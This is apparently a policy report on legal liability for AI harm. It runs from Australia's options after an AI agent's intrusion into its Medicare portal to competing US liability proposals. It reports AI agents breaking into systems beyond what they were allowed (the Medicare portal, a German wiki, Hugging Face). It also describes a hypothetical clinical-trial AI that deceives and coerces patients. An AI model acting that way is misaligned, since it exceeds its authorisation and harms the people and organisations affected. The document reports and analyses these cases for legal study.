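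The lawyer Blaine Hattie explained to Information Age why it would be difficult to prosecute a company for what its AI agent did. The obvious offence, unauthorised access to restricted data, requires intent and knowledge. An AI agent has no legal personality and so can have neither, and a prosecutor would have to attribute them to the company. Australia's federal Criminal Code lets a court find a company's intent in a corporate culture that tolerated or encouraged the offence. But the relevant rule is written for acts committed by an employee, officer or legal agent of the company, and software is probably none of these.

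Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer in November when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. One of the 18 recommendations suggests this may be the reason. Under it, agencies would consider a new "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that doesn't take reasonable steps to stop its model doing harm. A prosecutor would then have to prove poor precautions instead of intent. The offence would come too late for the Medicare breach, and any fine would go to the state, not to a victim.

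A civil claim looks more promising. Australia could sue OpenAI in its own courts, or in California under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers foreign computers and lets governments sue. Victims have two years from discovering the damage to sue under the Act, so Australia could probably still file in 2028. Governments do sue foreign companies. Mexico, for example, sued American gun makers for $10 billion. It lost in the US Supreme Court in June 2025 because a federal law shields the gun industry, but that law doesn't cover AI companies.

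Australia seems to have no figure for what the breach cost. Stone asked officials how much staff time the response had taken, whether they had needed outside help and what other work had been delayed, and nobody could say. Canada, by contrast, had calculated the cost of its search for Cosmos 954 to the cent. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for the official review cover whether current "offences, liabilities, penalties and enforcement mechanisms" are sufficient, but not what the breach cost or who should pay.

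### The five steps again

The case went differently from Chernobyl at most of the steps of a state claim, largely because the other side was a company.

OpenAI had admitted the cause, which Moscow never fully did in the case of the Canadian search. Ordinary courts could hear a suit. OpenAI also had money, staff in Sydney and plans for a large data centre there that still needed official approval, so Australia would have had little trouble collecting. In these respects OpenAI resembled Sandoz, the chemical company that paid the countries on the Rhine.

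No claim was made because the government chose not to pursue one and the loss was small. Nobody was injured, the data were statistics, and checking probably cost little by a government's standards. The two countries were already arguing over Australia's social media rules, and Australia wanted AI companies to invest. No government or company has given these as reasons for the lack of a claim, so this is inference, but minor reasons would be enough to explain why nobody claimed the cost of a few weeks of officials' time.

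The case involved so little harm that it is poor evidence of how a government would respond to a large harm. West Germany did little about Chernobyl even with DM 280 million at stake, but it had no solvent company to sue. As governments did in 1986, Australia asked for earlier warning next time.

### When a state answers for a company's AI

If the loss were far larger than the company could pay, a victim's government would look to the developer's government. General international law makes a state responsible only for its own wrongful acts. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the law has given the company governmental powers and it was using them, if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Licensing, buying from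 or regulating a company is not enough. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* notes that nobody has suggested Washington ordered the intrusion into the Australian system. If American officials had directed the test, the intrusion might count as an act of the United States.

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. On that reasoning, the American government would be responsible for an AI accident if it knew of the danger and didn't take reasonable steps against it. It had little reason to know about the Medicare portal in June. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents, so the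 government would have a weaker excuse if it ignored a similar accident in 2027.

Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries listed it as a voluntary norm, and Britain has since said that there isn't enough state practice to make it a binding rule. Even a claimant that proved a breach might get no money, because it would also have to show what loss the failure to act had caused. Argentina won on notification in the pulp mill case but got no compensation.

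No treaty covers AI harm in general. The Space Liability Convention would apply only if an AI system crashed a satellite or rocket into something, and the nuclear and oil treaties cover only their own industries. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its parties to offer remedies for human rights violations, but has no rule for compensation between states. Like a claim over Chernobyl, a claim against the United States would also have no court to hear it, unless Washington agreed to one.

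### Logs and radiation

Developers often argue that AI systems leave better records than most technologies, and in one respect they are right. The Medicare file shows what the agent tried first, when it moved on and what it wrote to the server. Radiation leaves no such record of what caused an individual illness. If an extra dose raises someone's lifetime risk of cancer from 40 to 40.1 per cent and they develop cancer, the formula for the weapon gives a 0.25 per cent probability that the dose caused it, which is too low for them to win in court.

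The source of the harm is harder to find with AI than with a nuclear accident. Chernobyl came to light abroad within two days, regardless of Moscow's wishes, and anyone with a radiation detector could have confirmed it. The break-in at the Medicare portal went unreported for almost twelve weeks, and Services Australia learned of it from the company that had caused it. Stone's main complaint is that AI companies hold nearly all the evidence and so have a great deal of power over what a victim can find out.

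Voluntary disclosure hasn't been reliable enough to make up for this. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't confirm its agents' takeover of a German wiki until Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. Existing reporting rules may miss such cases too. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, requires developers to report a loss of control over a model when it causes death or injury, which hacking a statistics portal does not.

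Courts can order AI companies to disclose their logs once a case begins. In the New York Times's copyright suit, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, and the European directive will give injured people a similar way to obtain evidence. But a victim has to know whom to sue before asking for the records, and the records must still exist. If the harm involved an altered open-weight model, there may be no records, because the model runs on the user's own computer and its original developer never sees what anyone asks it.

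## Liability rules proposed for catastrophic AI harm

After an AI disaster in the United States, victims would rely mostly on negligence and product liability law. Lawyers, insurers and legislators have proposed very different replacements. One proposal would make frontier developers pay for any catastrophe their models cause, however careful they had been. Another, which OpenAI has backed, would exempt developers from liability unless they had been reckless or intended harm.

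### Strict liability without a cap

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill, published in July, that any American state could adopt. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wants frontier AI to be subject to the strict liability that already applies to blasting.

The bill covers four kinds of catastrophic harm: at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, and over $1 billion in property damage. The deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. If one company's chatbots caused 100 unconnected deaths in a year, the families could sue under the bill, though they would still have to prove what caused each death. A family that sued after the sixtieth death would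 have to start under ordinary law, which the bill leaves in place.

The bill makes only frontier developers strictly liable, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and control one capable of catastrophic harm. It exempts businesses that use the model, cloud providers and ordinary users from this liability, and voids contracts that would make anyone else reimburse the developer. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, each is liable to the victims for the full amount. Suppose one frontier developer publishes a model, another retrains it, and the result does $10 billion of harm. If the first has gone bankrupt, the second must pay all $10 billion, even if it deserves only a fifth of the blame.

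The main argument for strict liability is that victims would struggle to get the evidence they need to prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) notes that the relevant design and safety decisions are known only inside the developers' labs. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, raises two objections: developers may be unable to prevent inherently unpredictable risks, and strict liability could slow an industry that governments consider strategic.

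The bill's weaker point is that it doesn't ensure developers can pay for the harm they cause. It sets no cap on damages, but it doesn't require insurance or create a fund. A developer with $200 million that caused $10 billion of harm could pay only 2 per cent of what it owed. A state could fix this by requiring a set amount of cover while leaving liability unlimited, as Japan does for reactors.

The rule on open-weight models is likely to be the most disputed. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or altered version. Supporters can argue that nobody can recall a published model, so the decision to publish is the developer's last chance to prevent the harm. But a company that earns nothing from the copies would be liable for what strangers do with them, and it might well stop publishing.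 That would hurt businesses that depend on free models, such as Tran's example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model.

The rule may also miss the publishers that matter most. The bill doesn't cover a company that trained a dangerous model with less than 10²⁶ operations, or a stranger who removes the safeguards from someone else's model. A Delaware publisher that dissolves after a year would normally face claims for only three more years.

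### Capped liability with compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version of nuclear liability law for AI. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap and without proof of fault, and would have to carry insurance. The rules would apply to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have.

Counting near misses makes this trigger much easier to meet. Suppose an AI agent takes control of a city's water pumps and staff regain control within an hour, after $3 million of damage. The developer would owe the $3 million regardless of fault, because the agent could have done far worse. Its insurer would then have a claim to investigate, which would help with the shortage of data that makes AI hard to insure.

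Someone would have to decide what "easily could have" means. American nuclear regulators set a discouraging precedent when they decided that the Three Mile Island accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence".

Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy limits liability anyway. If the law set a cap well above what the developer could pay and required insurance up to that cap, more money would therefore be available than under unlimited liability. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would mostly discourage companies from building models, without making them more careful. Insurance would also correct for optimism, because the developers that race ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and their premiums would depend on the insurer's estimate instead of their own.

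Nobody sells $200 billion of insurance. OpenAI had reportedly arranged $300 million, which is 0.15 per cent of that. A law that required the full amount would in effect ban frontier AI. Congress avoided this problem with nuclear reactors by requiring only as much cover as insurers would sell, but the same rule for AI might leave victims with a few hundred million dollars.

Trout also expects insurers to act as regulators. Insurers normally have little reason to pay for safety research, because their competitors benefit too. Trout thinks this obstacle would disappear for very large AI risks, because insurers would have to pool their money. Private pressure can be effective, as an example from the nuclear industry shows. After a power company ignored warnings from the industry's own inspection body, the inspectors shared them with the company's board and the regulator, and the chief executive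 lost their job.

CSIS describes the insurers now seeking to exclude AI risks from their policies as regulating "by withdrawal". It also notes that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and never developed a reliable way to check customers' security. Compulsory insurance would bring in more customers, but insurers could still refuse to cover the largest losses.

### Punitive damages for warning signs

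In an article for the magazine Noema, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, considers disasters whose damages nobody could pay, such as an AI system killing a million people. Weil proposes making developers pay for such risks earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal them.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial. When it can't recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The system was plainly not pursuing its developer's goals, and the same flaw in a more capable system might have been disastrous. Suppose that releasing it created a 1-in-a-million chance of human extinction. The developer would then owe a millionth of the value of everything that extinction would destroy, divided among the people it actually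 harmed. Each plaintiff would receive

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

where N is the expected harm that no court could ever compensate, C_P is the plaintiff's own loss and C_T is the total compensable harm. E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the larger risk. If precautions that halved the chance of this injury would also halve the risk of extinction, E_P is 1. If they would cut it by only 10 per cent, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average across all the compensable harm.

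To put numbers on it, value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, which is close to the figure American agencies use. Extinction would then cost $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that, N, is $80 billion. If the system did $400 million of compensable harm, three people who each lost $2 million would receive very different sums:

| Injury | E_P ÷ E_A | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Illness after the system deceived the patient | 1.5 | $600 million |
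| Illness after an ordinary dosing error | 1 | $400 million |
| Loss from a billing mistake | 0.1 | $40 million |

The formula rewards precautions that reduce the risk of extinction. Better billing software would reduce ordinary damages but not the $80 billion. Halving the extinction risk would save $40 billion, even if it prevented none of the smaller injuries.

Juries would need an estimate of N. Weil suggests testing how likely a system is to be able to cause a catastrophe by a particular route, and how likely it would be to do so if it could. If the first chance is 1 in 100 and the second is 1 in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe by that route is 1 in a million. Other routes would add to the total, so this figure is a minimum. The estimate has to reflect what the developer should have known when it released the system, not what the accident later revealed.

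*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) makes four objections. Punitive damages have never been used this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small harms that reveal a larger risk may be hard to find. Courts' estimates of that risk would vary widely. Developers might also decide that money is better spent on good lawyers than on safety.

The constitutional problem is serious because the patients' punitive damages in the example are 200 to 300 times their losses, and the Supreme Court has treated about ten times as a ceiling. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that American law would have to change, because it currently requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages and has never based them on harm that didn't happen. Weil thinks this change is more likely to come through legislation.

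In a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Weil answers the complaint about guesswork by arguing that every programme to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, even if no one writes it down. This is a fair reply, but a regulator can act on a rough estimate without turning it into a bill for $80 billion.

The warning might also never come. Suppose there was only a 1-in-10 chance that the system would do the $400 million of visible harm. If juries divide N among the people it actually harmed, the developer pays $80 billion one time in ten, so it expects to pay only $8 billion for an $80 billion risk. The formula could instead use the harm the developer should have expected beforehand, which is $40 million. The developer's expected payment would then be correct, but it would owe the patients $800 billion in total if the harm occurred. No AI company has that much cash, so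 the plan would run into the same problem it was meant to solve.

Weil concedes that the plan would work poorly where warnings are rare, and that it could tempt developers to suppress visible accidents without making catastrophes less likely. The weight on E_P is meant to limit that temptation. Weil would also require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so a developer could train a model only after persuading an insurer to cover it. In a February 2026 talk at Harvard College, Weil combined strict liability, insurance and punitive damages in one framework.

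Researchers disagree about how much to rely on lawsuits. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. But Weil also accepts, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability can't hold a leading lab responsible for harm done by rivals rushing to catch up.

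### Making the other developers pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) is the clearest proposal for an industry-paid layer of compensation. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. American insurers already do something similar when one of them fails and leaves customers with unpaid claims.

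If a developer caused $200 billion of harm and could pay only $131 billion, four other companies would owe the remaining $69 billion in proportion to how risky each one is. A company with 40 per cent of the combined risk would owe $27.6 billion, and one with 10 per cent would owe $6.9 billion. Friedman would estimate risk from figures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

Companies would then have a reason to watch each other. If each of the four rivals had a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of leaving $69 billion unpaid, a company that always owed a quarter would expect to pay

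4 × 0.001 × $17.25 billion = $69 million a year.

By the same method, the owner of one American reactor can expect to pay about $149,000 a year for accidents at other plants. The incentive for AI companies could therefore be far stronger, partly because there are so few of them. It is much less certain whether $69 million would slow down a company that expects to make billions by releasing its next model first.

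To address the worry that companies would gamble with their rivals' money, Friedman proposes making the responsible developer spend everything it has before its rivals pay. But he doubts that bankrupting a developer is always wise, since a foreign or less scrupulous company might buy its technology. The statute could set a lower threshold, such as a fixed sum.

Computing power and revenue are much better measures of a developer's size than of how careful it is. A company that spent heavily on safety would pay no less unless the formula gave it credit. The plan also depends on courts finding developers liable, so rivals would owe nothing if victims couldn't prove negligence.

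### A federal backstop

CSIS wants Congress to design a federal backstop now but hold it in reserve. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and work out which losses insurers won't cover. If Congress activated the backstop, private insurers would pay first, the AI industry next, and the government last.

The figures come from an industry coalition that included insurers, brokers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. It suggested roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. With a pool of $30 billion, the cost of three accidents would divide like this:

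| Total harm | Private cover | Industry pool | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $30 billion | $69.5 billion |
| $5 trillion | $0.5 billion | $30 billion | $4,969.5 billion |

Supporters present a guaranteed federal layer of AI insurance as the nuclear model. The coalition's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes American nuclear insurance as having a government layer above the industry's, and CSIS describes it similarly. For large reactors, this overstates the government's commitment, since Congress has promised only to review an accident that exceeds the industry's coverage and act as it sees fit. A guaranteed federal layer for AI would therefore give developers more protection than reactor owners now have.

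The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that fears about AI insurance will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is growing. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never take effect and would cost nothing. That is true only until Congress activates it, because developers and insurers may then take more risks even if no disaster follows. Tran also objects that a state guarantee would leave profits private while taxpayers cover the losses.

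The government may be financially exposed whatever Congress decides. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether frontier AI is too big to fail, meaning so important to the economy or national security that the government would have to rescue it. Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise to refuse a rescue, so they should charge for it in advance.

In Trout's scheme, developers above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on its risk. If a run carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million. Officials would put a price on each kind of disaster, and a survey of experts, including the developers themselves, would supply the odds. Each expert would also predict how the others will answer, and would earn money if their own answer proved more common than predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty without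 anyone having to know the right answer, but the experts could still be wrong, and they have never seen a disaster of this kind.

The fees would pay for safety research through a matching scheme that favours projects with many backers. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the standard formula would raise its total to $16 million, while a project with $4 million from a single developer would get no match. This would probably do more for safety than leaving the money in a bank, but it would not build up a reserve for victims, who would still depend on the state after a disaster. A similar proposal, *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, focuses on uses such as medical tools and self-driving cars.

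CSIS stresses that Congress would have to define the trigger for a backstop precisely. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. A backstop could avoid some disputes like this by letting an official certify each disaster, as the Treasury secretary does for terrorism. But officials may be reluctant to certify. In the first twenty years of the terrorism programme, the Treasury certified no attack, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013.

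### The Illinois shield

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), Senate Bill 3444, would have reduced developers' liability for "critical harm". As Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February, the bill defines critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

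Under one proposal, a developer would not be liable for catastrophic harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a report on its tests. It could also meet these conditions by accepting the European Union's code for general-purpose AI or by letting a federal agency test its models, provided it had written a comparable protocol.

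OpenAI supported the bill, saying that this approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). A shield also lets companies know beforehand what the law requires, so they can plan their spending on safety. Schwartzstein and Shleifer use a similar argument to justify lowering penalties for companies that follow the rules.

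In their version, though, a regulator writes the rules. Under the Illinois bill, a developer could write its own protocol, which would not have to meet any minimum safety standard. The developer would also keep its protection if it stopped following the protocol after release, when most of the harm would happen.

The shield would also remove liability for billion-dollar accidents, where the threat of damages is an effective deterrent for a rich developer. Under the bill, a careless developer whose autonomous agent caused $900 million in damage could owe all of it, while one whose agent caused $1.1 billion in damage would owe nothing.

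Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in very dangerous activities usually have to pay for harm regardless of their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved. Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require safety plans and make developers liable for serious harm to children.

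Illinois's SB 3444 seems to have stalled. The General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) lists no vote, and its last entry, from 27 March, extended a committee deadline to 24 April. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the governor instead signed a different bill, SB 315, on 6 July, and it takes effect in January 2027. It requires frontier developers to publish their safety practices, report serious incidents and pass independent audits, and Illinois is the first state to require such audits.

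### Congress in the autumn of 2026

The Trump administration prefers existing law to new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both think liability would work better. In October a new federal AI task force told developers to disclose incidents at once and repair the harm. But legal experts doubt that current law is strong enough, and it is unsettled how responsibility is divided between the developer and the customer who gave an AI agent its instructions.

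Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make developers and users liable under civil and criminal law when AI agents hack other systems, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Under Hawley's plan, developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

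Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the plan would not help much in cases that ordinary law already covers. It would matter more for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, which the main federal hacking law may not cover. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm said that hacking laws could be limited because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human hackers. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Several Republican senators were more worried about falling behind China.

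Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was meanwhile negotiating a wider bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would put developers under a duty of care to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether victims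 could sue over a breach. Even if they could, they would have to prove that the developer had done too little to prevent such risks.

The Senate bill would also override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had drafted a House bill in June that would override them for three years. Depending on its wording, such a law could block the Future of Life Institute's model bill in every state.

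### How the plans compare with the older regimes

The oil funds are used regularly because spills are frequent, contributors are easy to bill, and claims don't need any government's consent, even across a border. Each AI proposal lacks at least one of these advantages.

None of the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 caused anywhere near 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The model bill might therefore go unused for many years, unless courts read "significant disruption" of infrastructure broadly. Trout's near misses, Weil's smaller harms and Hawley's hacking cases would all come up more often. A court or insurer that handled a few such cases each year could learn, before a catastrophe, how to trace an agent's actions and price the damage.

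Trout's and Weil's insurance requirements would secure money before a disaster, but only as much as insurers were willing to cover. The industry money in the backstop might arrive only after a disaster, as it does for American reactors, and the money in Friedman's proposal would certainly arrive only then.

Victims could sue without a government's help under the model bill and under Trout's and Weil's plans. Under the backstop, the federal money might depend on an official certifying the disaster.

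Harm abroad is the largest gap. The model bill has the widest reach, since it applies if the harm occurred in the state, if it affected the state's residents, or if the AI model was merely available there. On a literal reading, someone harmed in Malaysia by an AI model on sale in New York could sue under a New York version of the bill. American judges may not accept this. In 1986 a federal judge in New York sent Bhopal gas leak victims' claims against Union Carbide back to India, although the company was American. A judgment against a Chinese developer with few American assets could be as hard to collect as Missouri's judgment against China.

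A treaty could address some of these problems. Tran examines the nuclear conventions, vaccine compensation schemes and financial rescues as possible templates, but deliberately does not propose a design. The nuclear conventions make the reactor's operator liable. It is harder to say who should be liable when an American company trains an AI model, a small company abroad adapts it and a hospital uses it. A high insurance minimum might exclude poorer countries. Tran also expects rivalry between the United States and China to make any agreement difficult.

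| Proposal | Who pays | Trigger | Standard | Cap | Money set aside beforehand | Who may claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model state bill | Frontier developers, jointly | 100 deaths, 500 injuries, infrastructure disruption or $1 billion of property damage | Strict | None | None | Anyone harmed; the state's attorney general can seek penalties |
| Nuclear-style liability | The developer and its insurer | A catastrophe or a near miss | Strict | Yes, above what the developer could pay | Compulsory insurance | Anyone harmed |
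| Punitive damages | The company that trained or deployed the model | A smaller harm linked to an uninsurable risk | Strict | None | Insurance that rises with capability | People who suffered the smaller harm |
| Shared residual liability | The other frontier developers | The responsible developer can't pay, or the bill passes a set sum | Depends on existing law | None proposed | None required | Victims with a valid claim against the responsible developer |
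| Staged federal backstop | Insurers, then the industry, then the government | A certified AI catastrophe | Depends on existing law | None for the government layer | Private insurance | Not yet settled |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers only if reckless or acting intentionally | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage | Recklessness or intent | None | None | Victims of reckless or intended harm |
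| Federal plans, autumn 2026 | Developers, and reckless users under Hawley's plan | Hacking or other harm by agents; catastrophic risk in the Senate talks | Recklessness, or a duty of care | None announced | None announced | Third parties under the CLAIM Act draft; otherwise unclear |
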